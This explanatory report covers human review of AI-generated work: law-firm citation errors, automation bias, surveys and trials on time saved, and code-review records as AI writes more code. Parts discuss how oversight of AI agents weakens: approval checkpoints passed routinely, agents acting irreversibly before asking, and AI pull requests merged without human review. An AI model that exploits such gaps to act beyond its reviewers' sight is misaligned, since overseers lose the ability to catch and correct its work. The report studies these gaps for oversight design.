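# Human review of AI-generated work: what checking costs, what it catches and how it affects trust

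## What does it mean to review AI-generated work, and why is it hard?

Human review of AI-generated work means a person checks something an AI system has produced, such as a report, a diagnosis, a legal brief or a change to a program, before anyone relies on it. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), organisations that use generative AI (systems that write text, code or images on request) want such a "human in the loop" for legal and reputational reasons, and they expect that person to have the authority to overturn the system's output.

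In an April 2026 case, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed documents in a New York bankruptcy court with wrong case citations that an AI tool had introduced. Ten days later one of its senior lawyers, Andrew Dietderich, apologised to the judge and conceded that the firm had not properly reviewed the citations, as Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reported. The firm's lawyers must finish two training modules before they get access to generative AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Dietderich's letter, quoted in The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Nobody followed the policy in this case. A second, internal review also missed the errors, PYMNTS reported,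 and the opposing side's lawyers found them.

### Review, verification and rework

Review, or checking, means that a person examines AI-generated work before it is used and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Verification is the part of review that tests a claim or behaviour against something outside the work, such as a source, a calculation or a test run. Rework means correcting or redoing AI-generated work that failed review or should have failed it. A lawyer who reads a draft motion to judge the strength of its argument is reviewing it. The lawyer is also verifying it when they search a case database to see whether a cited decision exists and holds what the motion claims. The corrected motion that Sullivan & Cromwell promised the court was rework.

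*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) defines verification more broadly, to include pausing before endorsing an output and considering other interpretations. The narrower sense is more useful for counting errors, since a reader can pause over a legal brief for an hour without learning whether a case it cites is real. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) uses "oversight burden" for all the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces in software development.

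Reviewers work at different moments. Some check a finished product, as the lawyers should have. Some approve an action before it happens, as when an AI agent (a system that carries out many-step tasks by itself) stops to ask whether it may delete a file or send a payment. Others supervise a process as it runs and step in if it goes wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is a "gate" if the output cannot take effect without their contribution, and a "switch" if the system carries on unless somebody intervenes. Someone who must sign a finished report or answer an agent's yes-or-no request is therefore a gate, while a supervisor at a dashboard is a switch. Someone who reads the logs every Friday is a weaker switch, able to change how the system behaves next week but too late for anything it did on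 Tuesday. If the organisation holds all output until Friday, however, the same reading can still stop a bad item.

The position of a checkpoint determines what the reviewer can see. A user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its later commands. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the request "notification rather than control". According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". Baum and Laux would still call it a gate, but they treat its usefulness as a separate matter that depends on the reviewer's capacities, information and authority. People cannot approve every action once agents take long chains of them, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research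 Priorities* (2026) recommends a mixture of approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review, set according to risk and reversibility.

### Why checking is not just a shorter form of making

A person who writes a market analysis learns its weak points along the way, such as a figure that was hard to source or a paragraph that rests on a guess. To a reviewer, every paragraph looks equally finished, so the reviewer does not know whether there is an error, where it would be, or how much checking is enough.

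Repeated readings lower the chance that a fault remains in AI-generated work, but by less each time. Suppose that one AI-drafted report in five contains a serious fault, and that a careful reading finds such a fault half the time. If the first reading finds nothing, the chance that a fault remains falls from 20% to about 11%. A second clean reading lowers it to about 6%, and a third to about 3%. Each reading takes about as long as the one before, and the chance never reaches zero. In practice, the reviewer knows neither the fault rate nor the detection rate. The calculation also assumes that the readings are independent, which is optimistic because a second reader may well miss the same fault on the same polished page.

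The time a check takes has little to do with the length of the text. A brief answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material can be quick to assess. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) makes this point about scientific research and adds that checking takes time even when the work turns out to be sound. The effort depends mostly on whether there is an easy external check. Anyone with database access can find out whether a court decision exists. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), auditing an experimental pipeline for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as building it, and the researcher ends up doing nearly as much thinking as without the AI. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, adds that people most want AI's help with unfamiliar and ill-structured problems, which tend to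 lack an easy check.

The surface of a text is little guide to its reliability. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that generation produces plausibility, while verification has to check reliability. A reader who checks that a reference has a credible name and a sensible title is checking the features that a text generator reproduces best. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte published a report for the Australian government, priced at 440,000 Australian dollars, that contained dozens of invented sources. According to Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026), a University of Sydney academic exposed it after coming across a book attributed to a colleague who had written no such book. Deloitte admitted using AI and paid back 98,000 dollars. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar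 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province that allegedly cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

Passing an automatic check can make faulty code look sound, much as tidy citations did for the consultants' reports. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, wrong and visibly failing a check in another third, and wrong but passing in the rest. Participants could find the faults in that last group only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or writing their own tests. Although the instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants handed over the faulty code in 43 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, and in 34 of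 those 43 they rated their confidence in it at four or five out of five.

### What research on automation already knew

Engineers met this difficulty decades before generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks, observed that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. That usually leaves two jobs, monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades without use, and an up-to-date sense of the state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to build that sense. Monitoring is hard because, as vigilance experiments had shown, even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost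 nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in. The company also asks the operator to judge the work of a machine it installed because the machine does that work better.

Not all of this applies to office work. The half-hour limit concerns people waiting for a rare signal, which describes someone supervising a running agent much better than someone reading a contract. The argument about skill applies more fully, since a person who no longer drafts contracts will gradually lose some of the knowledge needed to read them critically.

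In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) considered a computer "expert" that gathers facts from its user and then announces a solution. The user remains responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods saw this as a double bind, because the user has responsibility without real authority. Users either stop overruling the machine, because the consequences of doing so wrongly are too serious, or find grounds to distrust it and reject everything. People who refer a problem to a human specialist, by contrast, generally hand over authority and responsibility together. Today's reviewers have more options than Woods's user, since they can edit a draft or ask for another one, but when a deadline is near they have less time for either and are left with something close to accepting or rejecting the draft.

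Woods also noted that little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, and he proposed measuring this ability with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person tells correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The distinction matters because a reviewer who rejects every draft catches every fault without showing any ability to tell good drafts from bad ones.

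*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two problems in how people use automated systems. Complacency is poor monitoring of the system, and it appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. One law firm's experience does not prove a general pattern, but this research gives reason to doubt both safeguards the firm relied on, training modules and a second reader.

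Overreliance is a related but narrower term for accepting wrong AI output when one could have found the error. It refers to a particular occasion, whereas automation bias is a tendency in the person. Accepting the invented book in the Deloitte report was overreliance, because checking a library catalogue would have exposed it. The term does not cover accepting errors that no available check could have revealed.

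Generative AI's work is harder to review than the output of earlier decision aids, which mostly gave one prediction or risk score at a time. A reviewer now faces long texts or programs with no single right answer to compare them with, and agents that act faster than anyone can meaningfully follow, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their position paper is written to persuade, but it draws on studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests.

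Errors also turn up where few reviewers would think to look, such as a firm's citation of its own survey. The consultancy KPMG published a study of AI agents in October 2025. Infobae reports that only five of its 45 citations led to real sources, and that it gave 55% for a figure that KPMG's own survey of chief executives put at 71%. The findings come from GPTZero, a company whose business is detecting AI-written text, and KPMG has not acknowledged using AI for the study. Better models can help with the checking, but *Managing Verification Debt* warns that they may also produce more material, more tightly connected, in fields the reviewer knows less well.

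### Three questions, and what can answer them

Whether a check is worth doing depends on the resources it takes, the errors it catches and its effects on people. The resource is mainly time, and surveys have asked workers how much of the time AI saves them goes back into checking. The detection rate measures the share of faulty items that a reviewer finds, but it means little without some idea of how much sound work the same reviewer rejects. Checking can affect the reviewer's own skill and attention, as well as the goodwill between the colleague who sends an AI draft and the one who has to fix it. It also affects whoever must answer for a missed error, as Dietderich did when he took responsibility before the court.

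Different kinds of evidence suit different questions. In an experiment, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know what people missed, but the conditions are artificial. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze, and two tasks in three contained a fault, probably a far higher rate than most workplaces would tolerate. Records of deployed systems cover large amounts of real work, but they show what a reviewer did and seldom whether the approved item was wrong. They can also mislead about effort. In the programming tasks, people who dealt with the hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, against 43% for those who did not, presumably because they were reading and thinking, and a log would record that time as inactivity. Surveys and interviews are well suited to studying trust, strain and resentment. They are less reliable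 for studying detection, because people were nearly as confident after missing a fault as after catching one, although they did tend to rate their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they found it. Public scandals such as the court filing include only the errors that somebody found, so nobody can compute a failure rate from them. Much of what circulates about AI and programming is weaker still. Garousi drew on eight sources, seven of them blogs, posts and similar pieces by practitioners, and acknowledges that they illustrate a pattern without measuring how common it is.

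## How much of the time that AI saves goes into checking?

Using AI for a task saves time when prompting, checking and repairing together take less time than the person would need to do the task alone. Only some outputs need repair, so repair time counts in proportion to how often it happens:

prompt time + check time + (chance of repair × repair time) < time by hand

Suppose an analyst needs 60 minutes to write a market summary by hand. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 checking the draft, and three drafts in ten need a 40-minute repair. Repairs add an average of 12 minutes per summary, so each takes 32 minutes, 28 fewer than by hand. If she sent every draft unread, she would save 55 minutes, so checking and repair use up 27 of those 55, or about half. AI still nearly halves her working time, so a survey finding that half the saved time goes back into checking is compatible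 with a large net gain.

### What turns a saving into a loss

With these numbers, a single change would have to be large to erase the saving. She would break even if checking took 43 minutes instead of 15, or if every draft needed the 40-minute repair. Smaller changes can have the same effect in combination. If checking took 25 minutes and every second draft needed an hour's repair, she would be back at 60 minutes. The saving also shrinks as the person gets better at the task. A colleague who writes the same summary in 30 minutes, and who prompts, checks and repairs no faster than she does, loses two minutes by using AI.

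When a failed draft isn't worth repairing and the person has to start again by hand, AI saves time on average only if the chance of a usable draft is greater than the prompting and checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. For the analyst, that is 20 minutes out of 60, or one chance in three. For her faster colleague, it is two in three. Actual success rates fall on both sides of such thresholds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's researchers used coding agents in 2026, reports that the agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If each task took an hour by hand and 20 minutes to prompt and check, delegation would save considerable time on monitoring and very little on launching. It would lose time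 on writing code, unless the failed attempts contained reusable parts.

This calculation assumes that the analyst finds every fault. If she catches only half of the faulty drafts, she repairs 15% of all drafts instead of 30%, and her average time falls to 26 minutes, so careless checking makes her look more productive. The other 15% go out with their faults. If each of those later takes up four hours of somebody's time, that adds 36 minutes to the average summary, for a total of 62 minutes, which is longer than writing it by hand. The person who loses those hours may well be a colleague, in which case they will not appear in the analyst's answer to a survey about her own time.

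### What workers report

Four companies that sell workplace software have surveyed workers about the time AI saves or the time it takes to check its work. The largest survey comes from the Work AI Institute, whose sponsor, Glean, sells AI search and assistants to businesses. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports the institute's survey of 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, conducted between December 2025 and January 2026. They reported saving about 11 hours a week and spending 6.4 hours on what the institute calls "botsitting". Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* divides botsitting into 2.3 hours of supplying the AI with context, 2.2 of supervising its output and 1.7 of debugging. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* described it more narrowly, as checking the output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts.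 Counting the supply of context as prompting leaves about 3.9 hours a week for checking and repair.

Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) reports that Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, found that most people save between one and seven hours a week and that nearly 40% of the saved time goes into rework. Workday's "rework" includes fact-checking, so it covers much of what other surveys call checking. Zapier, which sells software for automating tasks across applications, surveyed more than 1,100 Americans who use AI at work in large organisations. They spend an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, according to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*. The bleakest figures come from Foxit, a maker of PDF software. TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?* reports Foxit's finding that, after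 validating AI output, executives save a net 16 minutes a week and other workers 14.

| Survey | Time saved per week | Time checking and fixing per week | Share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | about 11 hours | 3.9 hours (6.4 with supplying context) | 35% (58%) |
| Workday | 1 to 7 hours | no figure in hours | nearly 40% |
| Zapier | no figure | 4.5 hours | cannot be calculated |
| Foxit, executives | 4 h 36 min (implied) | 4 h 20 min | 94% |
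| Foxit, other workers | 4 h 4 min (implied) | 3 h 50 min | 94% |

Across the surveys, people report spending fairly similar amounts of time on checking and fixing, around four hours a week. The surveys differ mostly on how much time AI saves, which is harder to estimate because people have to imagine doing the same work without AI.

None of these accounts includes the wording of the questions, and the wording could change the result. If Glean's respondents reported 11 hours saved before subtracting the 6.4 they spend tending the tools, their net saving is 4.6 hours. If they had already subtracted that time, their net saving is 11 hours, and subtracting the 6.4 counts it twice. Glean treats the 11 hours as the figure before subtraction. So does Paul Leonardi, a professor of technology management and co-author of the study, who told the Los Angeles Times that most people don't realise how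 much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they report. That is plausible, but it also means that the respondents' estimate of 6.4 hours is unreliable.

Foxit's result is even more fragile, because it is a small difference between two large estimates. If workers misjudged either figure by half an hour a week, their 14-minute gain could be three times as large or a loss. The result is also a little surprising, given that 79% of workers in the same survey agree that AI is improving productivity.

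Estimates of the time saved also depend on who is surveyed. The consultancy BCG surveyed nearly 12,000 workers in 14 countries and regions, and more than 40% of the rank-and-file employees who regularly use AI said that it saves them at least a full working day a week, as Inc. Russia reported. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK employees, most of whom saw very small gains, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026). Regular users have presumably kept using AI because it helps them, so their average gain will look higher than that of a whole workforce.

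### Why people misjudge the saving

Even a careful respondent may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The gap makes sense if people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a day may report saving seven hours, even though nobody would have built it without AI.

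METR distrusts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know the research on misjudged savings, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards those with strong views about AI.

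Commercial surveys share these problems, and their sponsors also have products to sell. Glean blames much of the lost time on AI tools that lack a company's context, which its product supplies. Zapier recommends "orchestration", software that connects AI tools with other applications, and Foxit wants accurate AI built into document workflows. Such companies benefit from finding both that AI saves a lot of time and that much of it is lost without the right product. They may still report their figures honestly, but they choose which activities count as hidden labour and which figure to put first in the press release.

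Some of the sponsors' own data complicate the message. In Zapier's survey, workers without AI training spend less time on cleanup than trained workers, but only 69% of them say AI makes them more productive, compared with 94% of trained workers. Cleanup time can evidently rise along with the benefit, since people who use AI for more of their work have more output to check.

### What measured time shows

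Activity logs do not depend on anyone's memory. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring computer use, analysed the activity of 9,140 knowledge workers at 467 companies from April to September 2026. InfoCom's *ActivTrak* (2026) reports that groups of AI users had average workdays of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 hours for people who did not use AI. But busy people may be more likely to take up AI, and workers who finish tasks sooner may use the time to do more of them. To measure how AI affects the time a task takes, researchers have to randomly assign similar tasks to be done with or without it.

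*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

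Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI solution before throwing it away and writing his own. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of working time, or roughly eleven minutes of a two-hour task. Prompting, waiting and idle stretches took more, and the time saved on writing code and searching for information did not make up for all of this. Like the analyst's fast colleague, these developers worked quickly by hand, so they had little time to save, and there was a high chance that a suggestion would fail. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best, though the researchers call the evidence for that moderate.

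The developers logged their own task times, so the trial still relied partly on self-report. But they were recording work they had just done, and the tasks done without AI provided a comparison that survey respondents have to imagine. The 19% figure is now dated. Most of the participants used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and the researchers warned at the time that better tools might speed up the same people on the same projects.

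*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that in METR's next trial, which started in August 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Those who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited.

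METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its own data very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that holds, developers had some idea of where AI would help, even though their estimates of the average effect in the first trial were far off.

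Researchers can avoid the problem of withheld tasks by setting everyone the same task and giving everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains AI models. They were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Better models are evidently still reducing the human hours needed per result, at least on this task. But because nobody worked without AI, the pilot doesn't show how much time either group saved compared with working by hand.

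### Which tasks leave time over

The largest measured saving comes from a task that took almost no effort to check. In a trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with it, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). Automatic tests that the developers could see showed whether the server worked. Unlike METR's participants, who overestimated their speed, these developers underestimated it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that they estimated a gain of about 35%. Because people misjudge in both directions, researchers can't correct survey answers by subtracting a standard amount for optimism.

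Gains are smaller in ordinary work. *From Determinism to Delegation* also describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, and less experienced developers gained the most. Completing more tasks may not save everyone time, since each task may give a colleague more to read. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that slower code review reduces the gain from coding agents.

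Newer tools do not always save time. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) studied developers at a robotics business who tried an AI agent on two focus days. They did not complete more tasks with it, finish them faster or produce solutions that worked better. The agent did worst on the tasks most like those a language model had handled well in the researchers' earlier, tidier tests. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. From the first day to the second, work done with the agent came closer to work done without it in code quality and readability, but the gap in how well the solutions worked mostly remained.

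Outside programming, the most informative trials are in law, and their results depend heavily on what the AI does. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave some of 133 patent lawyers a custom drafting assistant. Independent attorneys who did not know which drafts came from AI users rated the AI users' drafts higher after both 10 and 90 days, according to Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The assistant saved about ten minutes on a 112-minute task at first, according to La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico*, but the time result at 90 days was statistically inconclusive. Counting only the hours saved would miss the improvement in the drafts. The lawyers reported their own times, Google paid for the experiment, and only 91 participants completed it.

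In an earlier experiment that La Gaceta also describes, Aileen Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time for the task by 30%, with no detectable loss of quality. Automatic summaries did not help, either alone or added to the highlights. This is probably because summaries take longer to check. Readers can judge highlighted text on the spot, but they have to go back to the original before they can rely on a summary.

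The stage at which people use AI also matters. In a trial with 91 law students by Nicholas Bednar and colleagues, those who used AI to prepare a first synthesis of the law wrote better work in less time, and later did better than the others at applying the material without AI. When students used AI to revise their own texts, weak texts improved and strong ones got worse. Good writers who use AI for revision therefore have to spend time checking each change or risk ending up with a worse text.

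AI saves the most time on well-defined tasks that the person would do slowly and can check quickly. It saves little time, and may add some, when an expert delegates familiar work whose requirements are mostly in the expert's head. For tasks between these extremes, the evidence does not support a general figure for net savings. Surveys suggest that people spend a third or more of the time they save on checking and repair, but no one has confirmed that share by timing a broad sample of office work. Anyone deciding whether to delegate a particular task will learn more from timing a few checks and a few tasks done by hand than from a survey average.

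## What happened to code review when AI began writing most of the code?

Software has the best records of what happens to checking when AI output grows. Teams keep their shared code on platforms such as GitHub, which log who proposed, commented on and approved each change, and when. Few organisations keep comparable records for legal drafts or market reports. Programmers have also handed over more of their work to AI than most professions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

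### How pull request review works

A pull request is a proposed code change that others can inspect before it enters the shared code. The author opens it with a description, and either the author or a routing tool picks one or more reviewers. Automatic tests usually run on the change. The reviewers read the altered lines and comment on particular places, and the author replies or revises. A reviewer then approves the change, rejects it or waits for another round. Merging adds the change to the shared code. If it turns out badly, someone can revert it, which means undoing it with another pull request. Besides finding defects, teams use review to pass on knowledge, keep colleagues aware of what is changing and share responsibility for the code, as Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) note in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*.

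A reviewer can also approve a pull request without writing anything, which researchers call a silent approval. The log looks the same whether the reviewer read the change carefully for half an hour or glanced at it for two seconds. A written comment is better evidence that somebody engaged with the change, although a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little reason to leave one.

### One company's order to double output

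The most detailed account, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), uses the internal records of one mid-sized company that sells customer-support software and employs several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, so they begin well before most of these developers used AI.

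To find out how much AI itself raised output, the researchers compared each developer's output after their first recorded use of an AI tool with the same developer's output in earlier months. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This method is called a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people started at different times. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues. Comparing the months before and after the order would have mixed its effect with that of anything else that changed in June 2025.

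Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after starting to use AI, a rise of 40%. If comparable colleagues went from 20 to 22 over the same period, perhaps because everyone had begun splitting work into smaller pieces, only the growth beyond theirs, about 27%, is attributed to AI. This assumes that without AI, adopters' output would have changed as their colleagues' did. Adopters' output was flat relative to their colleagues' in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. It would fail if people tended to start using AI in the same month they decided to work harder. The researchers checked for this and found that developers were active on about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

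Output barely changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. AI's own contribution is less certain, as estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method. The researchers consider a company with unlimited AI budgets closer to a best case than to an industry average.

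The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 volume, because it had more developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
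|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages are shares of different totals, because for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 by April 2026. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, roughly 65 of the later 310 compared with 39 of the first 100. But about 99 of the later 310 had no human review, compared with about 11 of the first 100. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Most of the additional human reviews were silent approvals.

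The staggered design does not cover these review figures. They describe one company over time, with no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of the company's decisions about it. Late in the period, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some of the fall in human review was deliberate and did not come from reviewers losing interest.

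Human review also became slower. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay does not seem to come from extra repair work. Waiting times for the slowest tenth of all pull requests rose through 2025, then fell because fewer pull requests received written human comments, not because reviewers had caught up. Among those that did receive such comments, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

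### What the stable revert rate can and cannot show

The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, that share should have risen. Reverts per developer increased about 1.4 times, but pull requests of all kinds increased 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also looked for less obvious repairs. After an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code within a week than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so most of the rise in bug fixes reflects people being busier in general after submitting AI-written changes. The remaining difference of about half a point could easily be due to chance.

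This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers missed nothing, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than patch it. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does working code that will be hard to modify next year. Developers may also prefer patching now that AI makes patches easier to write. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than any other kind. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

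The stable rate has several possible explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The human reviews that disappeared may have caught little, which is plausible if many were quick approvals of routine changes. Or the faults may be there but not yet visible. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a sample of merged changes with known faults, which the company's records do not contain.

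### The open-source record

Open-source projects publish their code and review discussions, so anyone can repeat this kind of analysis across thousands of projects. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted pull requests with 174,567 others from the same projects and periods. Among merged pull requests that a person had written with an AI agent, 79.0% had received no comment or review from any person other than the author, compared with 19.8% of merged pull requests with no recorded AI contribution. Among pull requests that people closed without merging, 59.9% of the AI-assisted ones had received no such response, compared with 25.5% of the others.

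The contrast was sharpest for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. Projects normally look hardest at such people, and their pull requests attracted the most reviews without AI but the fewest with it. Their merged AI-assisted pull requests went in after an average of 0.18 days, a little over four hours, compared with 3.68 days without AI. Gao and colleagues suspect that the AI-assisted changes were mostly easy ones but did not test this. Another possibility is that many of these contributors had permission to merge their own work. The researchers measured code ownership just before each project's first AI-assisted pull request, so a team member who joined later would count as an outsider.

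However, only 1.3% of the pull requests that agents opened under their own accounts received no human response. This share is most likely lower than the share for agent-assisted pull requests opened by people because of how responses are counted. A person's comments on their own pull request don't count as outside review. But when an agent opens the pull request, the person who gave it the task counts as an outsider, and a single comment from them is enough for the pull request to count as reviewed.

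Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, ran into the same problem in another collection of public projects. Only the developer who had invoked the agent examined 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, while 21.5% of human-authored ones had no independent reviewer. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Both definitions are defensible, so it matters how a reported review rate classifies the developer who invoked the agent.

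The findings also depend on when the data were collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the level for human-authored ones. Open-source projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and later applied their usual review habits to it. At the company that ordered double output, the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%. Unlike most volunteer projects, the company had a target to meet and had bought automated review to help meet it. A third kind of study, which follows individual reviewers, found that they approved more and commented less over time. These trends can all be real, since a project may review more of its agents' changes while each reviewer looks at them less closely.

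A log of who responded is also a poor measure of how much work the response took. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. So although some AI-written changes pass without human review, the ones people do discuss take more rounds to settle.

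### How maintainers have restricted AI contributions

Maintainers, who run open-source projects and decide what gets merged, have responded with rules, most of which allow AI under certain conditions. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required some human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects reject AI-generated work altogether because of doubts about where the code came from, its quality or who would answer for it.

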